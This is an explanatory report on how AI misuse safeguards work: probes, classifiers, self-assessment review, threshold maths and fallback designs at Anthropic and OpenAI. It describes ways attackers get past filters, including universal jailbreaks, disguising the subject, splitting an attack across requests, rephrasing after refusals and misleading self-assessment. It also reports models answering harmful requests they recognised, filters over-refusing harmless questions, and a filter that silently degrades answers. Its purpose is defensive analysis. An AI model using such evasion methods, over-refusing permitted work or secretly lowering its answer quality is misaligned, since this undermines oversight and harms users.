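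Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list $W$, sums the results and adds a constant, $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns this raw score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Training finds good values for $W$ and $b$.

Each label in the training data covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify the text while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a poison. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic's engineers therefore gave the most weight to tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the shared opening had little effect on training. They also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time to keep one odd word from triggering a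 block.

Probes need very little computation. Anthropic estimated that a probe on a mid-sized open model from Google needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, roughly twenty thousand times as many. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a serious problem for biologists and chemists who have to use the filter.

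The final system therefore uses the probe to screen everything and a Haiku-based classifier to check what the probe flags. It adds their raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. For example, a chemist might ask a harmless question about solvents that the probe scores at +2, which is suspicious, and the classifier scores at −4. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which is below a threshold of zero, so the chemist gets her answer. The pair did better than either part alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

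During December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. It recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

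| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Computing cost | Queries refused in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one vulnerability in the final system. At the old system's rate they would have found about four, but the counts are so small that the difference could be partly luck. The three newer systems had eight in total, compared with about nineteen at the old rate, which is better evidence of a real improvement. However, Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns, and the systems guarded different models.

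Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Expert attackers outside the programme did find some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper also reports that ordinary software bugs can work as jailbreaks. For example, a classifier can't block traffic that a bug keeps from reaching it.

### Two refusal rates for the older system

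The 2025 paper reports 0.38% for the first classifiers, while the table in the 2026 paper reports 0.073% for the "last generation". The figures describe different systems, and Anthropic measured them differently.

The 0.38% figure is the increase in refusals, in percentage points, when Anthropic added the 2025 classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. The sampled conversations came from the free and Pro versions of Claude's app. For the later paper, Anthropic rebuilt the older design, set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and found that it refused 0.073% of queries in its first week in production. A conversation can contain many queries, so the rate per conversation will usually be higher than the rate per query, even for the same filter.

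The size of the drop in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic announced a fall of 87%, from 0.38% with the old system to 0.05% with the new one. Compared with the rebuilt system's 0.073%, the fall was about 32%. The final system also refused more than the two versions just before it, which had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%. On this evidence, the new techniques let the filter run on far less compute and probably made it harder to beat, but the improvement for users with harmless requests was modest.

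The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all refused queries, including any harmful ones. The filter therefore wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

### Filters for a whole subject

These figures are for a filter for weapons questions. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, less than 5%, is a share of sessions rather than queries, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in units probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Both filters work in much the same way, but Fable 5's rules were far broader, and Anthropic set its thresholds more cautiously.

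Fable 5.1's cyber filter applies broader rules using the same two stages as Fable 5's, a probe followed by a separate language model. To train the filter, Anthropic gathered exchanges that broke those rules and created variations that imitated the jailbreaks it feared most. Over several rounds, it had automated attackers look for ways past the filter and added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because those would let one person attack many targets.

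The company also tested the filter on real cybersecurity traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It sampled sessions, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the new filter would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. This traffic is much closer to a security team's daily work than WildChat is. But if the language model misjudged some of the same defensive sessions as the classifier, the test would miss those false positives.

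OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Anthropic's paper, which cites OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a lightweight filter checks for high-risk subjects, and a classifier that needs more compute runs only when the filter finds one. For biology, OpenAI describes the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content concerns biology.

Anthropic contrasts this with its own weapons filter, whose first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter sends every biologist's questions to the second stage. This uses computing time but doesn't block anyone. A topic filter is vulnerable to attacks that hide the subject, such as the one with the food flavourings, because an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Fable 5.1's cyber probe, which forwards anything related to cybersecurity, seems closer to OpenAI's approach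 than to the one in Anthropic's paper.

### Letting the model report on its own conversations

All of these systems decide immediately whether a user gets an answer. In October 2026 Anthropic described a method that flags conversations for later review without affecting the answer. The method, presented in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user sees none of this, and it does not become part of the conversation.

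The method needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A Chinese summary of the research, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computing at less than 2%.

On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. Because these figures are measured against another AI system, they don't capture any kind of misuse that both systems miss.

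Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations for harm in two steps, according to 凤凰网. First, Claude Mythos Preview read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Then Claude practised in simulated conversations and earned points for things like naming the right type of harm and giving a priority close to the one Mythos Preview gave. Larger models did much better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. The skill also carried over to new areas. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud.

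When Claude assesses its own work, an attacker who has persuaded it that a request is innocent may also mislead its assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier is at least out of reach of the prompt that fooled the main model.

Some evidence suggests that a model can recognise a harmful question and still answer it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 benchmark, found that general language models did much better than specialised filters on the market when asked whether a question was harmful. It also found that models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large. A model that gives a bad answer may therefore still report it accurately. This is less reassuring when an attacker knows about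 the self-assessment and writes a prompt to mislead it too.

### How far review can replace blocking

Review has an advantage for users with harmless requests, because they still get an answer after a false positive. A filter that blocked 1% of harmless conversations would annoy a lot of people. If those conversations were flagged for review instead, a reviewer could start with the most urgent flags and leave most of that 1% unread.

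Review can also reveal patterns that no single request shows. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups flags by organisation each night and sends its safety team the accounts with several serious flags in a day. In one investigation, Anthropic used this process to find more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which it reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. In September, the process led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

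Much of the advantage of using self-assessment in review comes from attackers not knowing they have been flagged. When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live filter, attackers succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it. They learned from each block which wording to avoid, then rephrased and tried again. A good result in review therefore does not show that self-assessment could replace the classifiers that block.

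The main drawback of a nightly check is that the user already has the answer by the time it runs. Whether that matters depends on how much harm one answer can do. A scam needs many victims, so closing the account after a day prevents most of the damage. A nightly check might also interrupt a novice who needs weeks of help to make a weapon. But an expert missing one step, or someone who wanted a single working exploit, could finish in an evening.

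According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking of biology requests in contractors' chats, along with the record of what the filter flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the contractors' messages. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened only because the raw transcripts still existed, and the review would have come too late to withhold answers if one of the contractors had been building a weapon.

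Many business customers do not want Anthropic to keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, November 2026) describes a test version of a system for customers whose data Anthropic does not retain. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This removes one obstacle to review, but software still examines the customer's conversations.

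A mistake in review can also harm an innocent user more than a block would. A block limits one output, but under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a suspected violation can lead to a warning, slower service or the loss of the account. For a penetration tester whose normal work looks like an attack, such a penalty could be worse than an occasional answer from a weaker model.

The low-risk cyber requests that Anthropic now blocks as a safety margin are probably the best candidates for review instead of blocking. One scan of a public server gives an attacker very little, while a hundred scans followed by questions about break-ins would stand out in a nightly check. Replacing blocking with review would be much harder to justify for ransomware or dangerous virology. So far Anthropic has added review without giving up blocking. Zhang and colleagues call self-assessment an additional layer, and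 Fable 5.2, released the following month, still has what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards".

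## Setting the threshold and the safety margin

After training a classifier, engineers choose its threshold, which determines how many harmless requests it blocks for each additional harmful request it catches.

### The trade-off curve

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and setting the threshold means picking a point on it. Retraining the classifier can produce a better curve, with fewer false positives at the same recall. The invented figures below compare two classifiers:

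| Recall | False positives, older classifier | False positives, better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 95% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
| 99% | 0.38% | 0.05% |

A company with the older classifier can cut false positives from 0.38% to 0.05% by raising the threshold. Recall then falls from 99% to 90%, so ten times as many harmful requests get through. Switching to the better classifier makes the same cut without losing recall. Users with harmless requests notice the same improvement either way, and if the company announces only the fall in false positives, readers can't tell which change it made.

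A fair comparison of classifiers holds one of the two rates fixed. In its 2026 tests of weapons filters, Anthropic set competing classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured how many stored attacks got past each one.

The August update to Fable 5's biology filter is harder to interpret. Anthropic said the retrained classifier was better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, which would mean a better curve. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the filter blocks less. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but in its announcement it quantified only the fall in fallbacks, not recall.

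### When to block a request that is probably harmless

The best point on the curve depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and $H$ the expected harm of wrongly letting a harmful one pass. A block is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so blocking costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Letting the request pass costs $pH$ on average. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

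$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as passing a harmful one, the filter should block any request that is more likely harmful than not. If passing a harmful request is a million times worse, the filter should block any request whose chance of being harmful is above 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million. It should then block a request with a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, even though by ordinary standards that request is harmless.

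This is a standard result in decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version and uses credit cards as an example. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because the customer is annoyed, approving an honest purchase earns it 2%, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Stopping a fraud is worth $20, because it may prevent others. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above about 2%. Refusing purchases at that 2% level is right even though most of the customers turned away are honest.

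### What moves the line

The line moves when either cost changes. These values are again invented:

| Situation | C | H | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses, and no other model has the ability | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The filter passes the request to a weaker model | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The filter refuses, and rival models can do nearly the same | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

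Fallback reduces the harm of each wrong block because the user still gets an answer of some kind. A company that follows the formula will therefore make its filter stricter when it has fallback, which may surprise a biologist who expects fallback to soften a strict filter.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's first-stage probe could flag 5.5% of traffic, and the after-the-fact review that Zhang and colleagues describe can run at a 1% false-positive rate. Neither kind of flag stops the user from getting an answer, so $C$ is close to zero.

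Rival models lower $H$ because an attacker blocked on Fable can get the same help from them. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks assigns the lowest severity to any jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have, whatever else it does. The fallback model, Opus, also counts as an existing tool, so if it could answer a harmful request as well as Fable, sending the request to it would prevent no harm.

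Vetting users lowers $p$ but doesn't change the threshold. Elkan also worked out how a probability should change when the base rate does. If harmful requests become a hundred times rarer relative to harmless ones, the odds that any particular request is harmful also fall a hundredfold. Suppose a request to turn a known flaw into a working exploit has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful when it comes from the general public, and the threshold is one in 10,000. The filter should block it. If vetting makes malicious users a hundred times rarer, the chance drops to about one in 100,000, and the filter should allow the same request.

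The calculation assumes that harmful requests look the same in both groups. They might not, because a malicious person who gets through vetting is probably more skilled and careful than most. Vetting is still a good reason to set different thresholds. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risky and routine biology tasks, argues against holding an open consumer assistant to the same standard as a platform for verified scientists.

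All three quantities also vary from one request to the next. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each cyber request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much the answer would help defenders
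- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The ratings for attacks correspond roughly to $H$, and the benefit to defenders to $C$. How often legitimate users make a request stands in for $p$, since a request they rarely make is more likely to come from an attacker. The framework doesn't turn the ratings into a single threshold, because the threshold depends on how much risk an organisation will accept.

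### Ten million requests

Suppose a filter checks 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 99 of them. The two false-positive rates below come from Anthropic's reports on its newer and older weapons filters. The example treats both as rates per harmless request, and the other numbers are invented.

| | 0.05% false positives | 0.38% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 99 |
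| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 38,000 |
| Wrong blocks for each right one | about 50 | about 384 |

About 98% of the requests that even the better filter blocks are harmless. People who hear that it catches 99% of harmful requests and flags only one harmless request in 2,000 tend to expect far more of its blocks to be correct, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that predict misbehaviour by AI models, guards against this mistake by counting a monitor as informative only if at least 70% of its flags would be right when 8% of cases are bad. To reach 70% in the invented traffic, where one request in 100,000 is harmful, the filter could make only about 42 wrong blocks in 10 million requests.

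However, a low share of correct blocks doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong. If a wrong pass is a million times worse than a wrong block, the single miss does 200 times as much harm as the 5,000 wrong blocks combined. Catching that last harmful request would justify a much wider filter, with up to a million more wrong blocks and a false-positive rate of about 10% instead of 0.05%.

The average request in this example has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, ten times the one-in-a-million threshold. If the filter could not distinguish between requests, the company would have to block everything under this formula. A request should pass only if something about it makes it at most a tenth as likely to be harmful as the average request.

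False positives also add up over a long piece of work. If each harmless request has an independent chance $f$ of a wrong block, the chance of at least one wrong block in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a programmer leaves a coding agent to work through 100 requests, the chance of at least one interruption is about 4.9% with the filter that has the lower rate and 32% with the other.

Wrong blocks are probably not independent, because they fall mostly on people whose work is close to the filtered subjects. Suppose that 1% of users face a 5% false-positive rate and everyone else faces none. The average is still 0.05%, but nearly every 100-request session in the affected group is interrupted at least once. The share of all sessions with an interruption falls from 4.9% to about 1%, which looks like an improvement even though the total number of wrong blocks is the same.

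Needing many answers can also work against the attacker. If making a weapon takes 30 answers, and the filter independently catches half of such requests, the chance that all 30 pass on the first attempt is about one in a billion. But attackers can retry blocked requests, and a universal jailbreak that gets one request past the filter will probably get the others past it too.

### Anthropic's case for a wide margin

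When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it said that it sets its classifiers to trigger even on requests it knows are "likely benign", so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this safety margin "much larger than in any prior launch" for Fable 5.

The formula supports a wider margin for two reasons. Fable 5's underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so wrongly allowing a request could do more harm and the threshold had to be lower. The classifiers were also still imprecise, so they gave many harmless requests a small but real estimated chance of being harmful, enough to exceed a low threshold. Better training can shrink the part of the margin caused by imprecision without changing how much risk the company accepts.

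Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Probably no reasonable value of $H$ would justify treating that question as dangerous in itself. More likely, the launch classifier could not separate schoolwork from research reliably enough, and Anthropic preferred to block both.

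Anthropic also argues that a margin limits the damage from jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. A routine question about a bug scores 30, and a request for a chain of working exploits scores 90. An attacker then finds a trick that takes 25 points off any score:

| Request | Score with the trick | Threshold of 70, no margin | Threshold of 20, wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
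| Routine question about a bug | 5 | Passes, as it did before | Passes |
| Chain of working exploits | 65 | Passes | Blocked |

With the wide margin, the trick gets the attacker a harmless answer. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It ranks a narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, between a minor jailbreak and a universal one.

Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor category. The best known came from Amazon researchers, whose report reached the US government shortly before it imposed export controls. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including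 the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the safety margin worked, because the findings don't show what the trick would have produced if someone had aimed it at something worse. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

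A wide margin also creates more minor jailbreaks, because the filter blocks more harmless material that people can then find ways to get. To outsiders, each of these jailbreaks can look like a breach of a dangerous model. In June, a breach that Anthropic considered harmless contributed to all users losing access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

### Scores are not probabilities

The formula requires the true probability that a request is harmful, but a classifier outputs only a score. Elkan discusses a common type of classifier whose scores tend to be far too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. He recommends finding the threshold for such a classifier by testing on data.

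Today's safety filters have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The gap ranged from about 9 to 26 percentage points across the guard models it compared. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a security filter's decision was correct, and on new kinds of data even the best calibrated of them was off by about 20 points. An error of nine points is 90,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million probability, so these scores can't be used to set a threshold that low.

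A company can't easily confirm by testing that a threshold is low enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million of the requests below a certain score are harmful, it would have to check about three million of them and find none harmful. It would have to repeat the check after each retraining.

Companies therefore tend to choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to match, as Anthropic did when it tuned its weapons filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat. They can measure that rate with a few thousand ordinary conversations. But choosing a rate also implies a judgment about how much worse it is to let harmful content through than to block harmless content, even if nobody at the company has written that judgment down.

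A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set several monitors to flag about 1% of plainly worded harmless prompts. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 30% and 40% of reworded harmless prompts. A filter tuned on everyday chat could similarly flag far more harmless prompts from a novelist, or from a lawyer who writes in hypotheticals.

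### How bad is a wrong pass?

Some companies can look up both costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that checks an AI model's draft replies to customers. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior employee review a correct draft costs $0.42. By the formula, a draft should be reviewed if it has more than about a 1 in 120 chance of being wrong. An engineer can tune this monitor in an afternoon and later check the savings against the accounts.

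Nobody has reliable estimates of the harm from catastrophic misuse. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of cyberattacks does most of the damage, so the expected harm depends mainly on the rarest cases. Suppose a harmful request that gets past the filter has a 99% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and a 1% chance of causing 100 million. The average harm is about one million units. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% instead gets an average of about 11,000, and would set the blocking threshold nearly a hundred times higher. Two people who agree about almost every request could therefore want very different filters.

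Researchers have tried to estimate such harms directly. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score for biological misuse that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines estimates from panels of human experts and of language models, and analyses how uncertain the results are. Company policies are vaguer. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe, rather than specifying in advance which test results would show that the model has crossed a biological or chemical threshold.

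The base rate of harmful requests is often just as uncertain. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) studied three models that refuse more often when a prompt includes an image. The image prevented 5 to 18 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests, but it also added 23 to 51 refusals per hundred borderline harmless ones. The paper calculated how many times worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal to justify the extra caution. That number differed by a factor of 2.4 between the models, but by a factor of 100 depending on whether one request in ten or one in a thousand was harmful, which the study had no way of measuring.

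The million in the example is therefore not an estimate. A company can use the formula to work out which way to move its threshold when a rival catches up or a vetting programme opens, but not to show that Fable 5's margin was the right size.

### Harmful requests that look harmless

The arguments so far for a safety margin depend on the harmful requests a filter misses scoring just below the threshold. If they score no higher than ordinary conversation, a company can block many more harmless requests and catch almost no additional harmful ones.

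*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each written in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. Four filters, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, did worst on the indirect versions. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer wording, the best filter missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

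Karne then lowered the threshold for flagging until the filters flagged 10% of harmless prompts, a hundred times the lowest rate he tried. More than a third of the 344 harmful requests still got through. In the ten-million-request example, a rise to 10% seemed worthwhile if it caught the one remaining harmful request. Karne's result suggests that a company could accept that many false alarms and still miss that request.

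Combining several filters barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. Retraining helped much more. When Karne trained one filter on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its recall on the requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%. The filter had given indirect requests low scores because it had learned to treat blunt language as a sign of harm, and no threshold could correct that.

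It isn't clear how far this applies to Fable. Karne's four filters check only the user's prompt, while Anthropic's exchange classifiers also check the answer, which may reveal what an indirect question was about. Perhaps the best argument for breadth is that a classifier that only has to recognise biology doesn't depend on the wording that attackers find easiest to change. Someone who asks in mild terms about making a virus more infectious has hidden the intent but is still asking about viruses, and Fable 5's launch filter would probably have caught the question for that reason alone.

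Attackers have also disguised the subject by having a model call chemicals "food flavorings". *BioSecBench-Refusal* points to another gap. A biology request may sound routine but contain dangerous data, such as a genetic sequence. Agents that could reason about the biology sometimes found threats that more superficial filters missed, but frontier models still failed to recognise many of them.

Attackers can also split an attack across several requests. Linder and colleagues warn that judging requests one at a time can miss a serious attack when each request contributes only a little to it. Each request may deserve a low score, so the company needs to look at the whole series.

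### Budgets and ceilings

Two recent proposals avoid estimating the probability of harm for each request. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) starts from a cap on how many legitimate biology questions a system may interfere with, such as 20%. He picks the strictest threshold that stays under the cap with a margin for statistical error, and declares the task infeasible if there is none. The model's own refusals can make the task infeasible. On one set of legitimate questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused about a third before any filter was added, so no filter setting could have met a 20% cap.

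A cap of this kind protects scientists and forces a company to admit when its classifier isn't good enough to use. But meeting it doesn't show whether the remaining protection is adequate, and Mahato states that his study does not measure any reduction in biological risk.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start instead with a ceiling on the total expected harm that a model may add. The developer pays testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they take. Experts estimate how long a novice would need to cause a disaster with and without the model, and how much time such people are willing to spend trying. The developer then uses these estimates to convert the testers' hours into an estimate of added risk.

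Suppose a novice would need 2,000 hours without the model and 500 with an unfiltered version, and that getting past the filter takes 1,000 hours. The novice would then need 1,500 hours with the filtered model, which still saves 500. The added risk depends on how many people would persist for 1,500 hours but give up before 2,000. If the estimated risk is above the ceiling, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. If it is well below, the developer could loosen the threshold and test again.

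The time a safety margin adds to an attack is a better measure of its value than recall on a fixed set of prompts, because a margin is useful only if it slows attackers down. A margin that skilled testers get round in an hour would add almost nothing to that time, however many harmless requests it blocked. The developer must also keep testing after release, since attackers get better and share what they find.

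The method still relies on expert judgement for its most important inputs, including how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. The worked example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic widened Fable 5's biology filter partly because of well-resourced groups. A developer would need a separate estimate for those groups and would have far less evidence to base it on.

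## Choosing what happens when a request is flagged

When a request scores above the threshold, the developer's software can refuse it, return an error to the program that sent it, pass it to a weaker model, give a worse answer without telling the user, or pause for a further check. Each response burdens honest users in a different way and gives attackers a different amount of information about the filter.

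| Response | What an honest user loses | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | The answer | This wording triggers the filter |
| **Error sent to a program** | The answer, and perhaps the rest of the job | The same, in a form that software can read |
| **Visible fallback** | Some quality | The same, plus whatever the weaker model answers |
| **Silent reduction in quality** | Some quality, and confidence in every other answer | Little, unless they compare answers |
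| **Pause for another automated check** | Time, and sometimes the answer | Something looked suspicious |
| **Loss of access during human review** | Days of work, including unrelated work | The company has noticed the account |

A response that makes clear to an honest user what happened gives an attacker the same information. Attackers can use it because they can keep trying, as they did when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter.

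### What Fable users and programs receive

In June, Fable 5's fallback model was Opus 4.8. By the launch of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic was sending flagged requests about biology and AI development to the newer Opus 5, but flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which also send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

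When a request is flagged, Claude's apps automatically switch to another model and show the user which one answered. A program that calls Fable through the API gets a refusal by default. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives as a normal reply and usually gives a category, such as cybersecurity, biology or frontier AI development. Because the reply counts as a success, software that checks only for errors will miss it, and a company's assistant could return nothing to some customers without its monitoring showing a fault.

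Developers can choose automatic fallback instead. In June, automatic fallback worked only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*. Developers can now let Anthropic pick a model for each category or name their own. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallback models for Fable 5 and 5.1. The reply names the model that answered. If the fallback model is overloaded, the program still gets the refusal.

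When a filter blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges the customer if the category is biology or AI development, but not if it is cybersecurity. It charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards, and only in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives".

Even if the volume is low, the rate can be high among the few customers who are biologists, and they would pay for the wrong refusals too.

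### How OpenAI handles flagged cyber requests

OpenAI has also switched users to a weaker model. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the safeguards. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the answers that OpenAI's monitor flagged belonged in the risky categories. These figures suggest that a borderline request could easily be sent to the weaker model by mistake, though they don't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

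According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding tool, the weaker model was GPT-5.2. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to this model until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction ended. A programmer whose login code repeatedly set off the monitor could therefore lose access to the stronger model even for unrelated work.

Users did not always know about the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post written a week after the release, a paying customer complained that Codex had become slower and felt different. The customer turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This is one person's report, and by April, Vaughan described both a notice in the product and the model's name in the logs. But the banner quoted in the guide warns of possible cybersecurity risk and slower responses without mentioning a different model.

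OpenAI described a different design for GPT-5.6, released in June. Codex pauses while another automated check runs, then either continues or withholds the content. While they wait, users may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that Codex would not "silently switch models through this control", so the user chooses whether to switch. However, many risky-looking requests in a short time can still trigger temporary checks on everything the account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models.

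OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later help page, describes the same delay in ChatGPT. An OpenAI example for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT instead shows a refusal, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. In Codex, OpenAI describes automatic rerouting of flagged cyber requests. The suggestion to rephrase helps an engineer whose request was misunderstood, but an attacker would also try rephrasing after a refusal.

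The penalty is harsher for programs that call OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and the program then receives an error. If a customer doesn't label its individual users, the whole organisation can lose access. If the customer does label them, OpenAI can suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Anyone wrongly suspended can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

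For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. It probably does this because it has no stored conversations to review later.

Human reviewers in this system look at accounts and patterns of use rather than approving individual answers before they are sent. A coding agent can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon, so holding each flagged one for a person to read would usually stop the job.

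### The hidden filter on AI development

Anthropic chose to have only one of Fable 5's new filters, the one for frontier AI development, silently reduce response quality. It said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a filter would also stop people who ignored the terms.

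According to the original system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would make Fable's answers less useful for this work by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected most of the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

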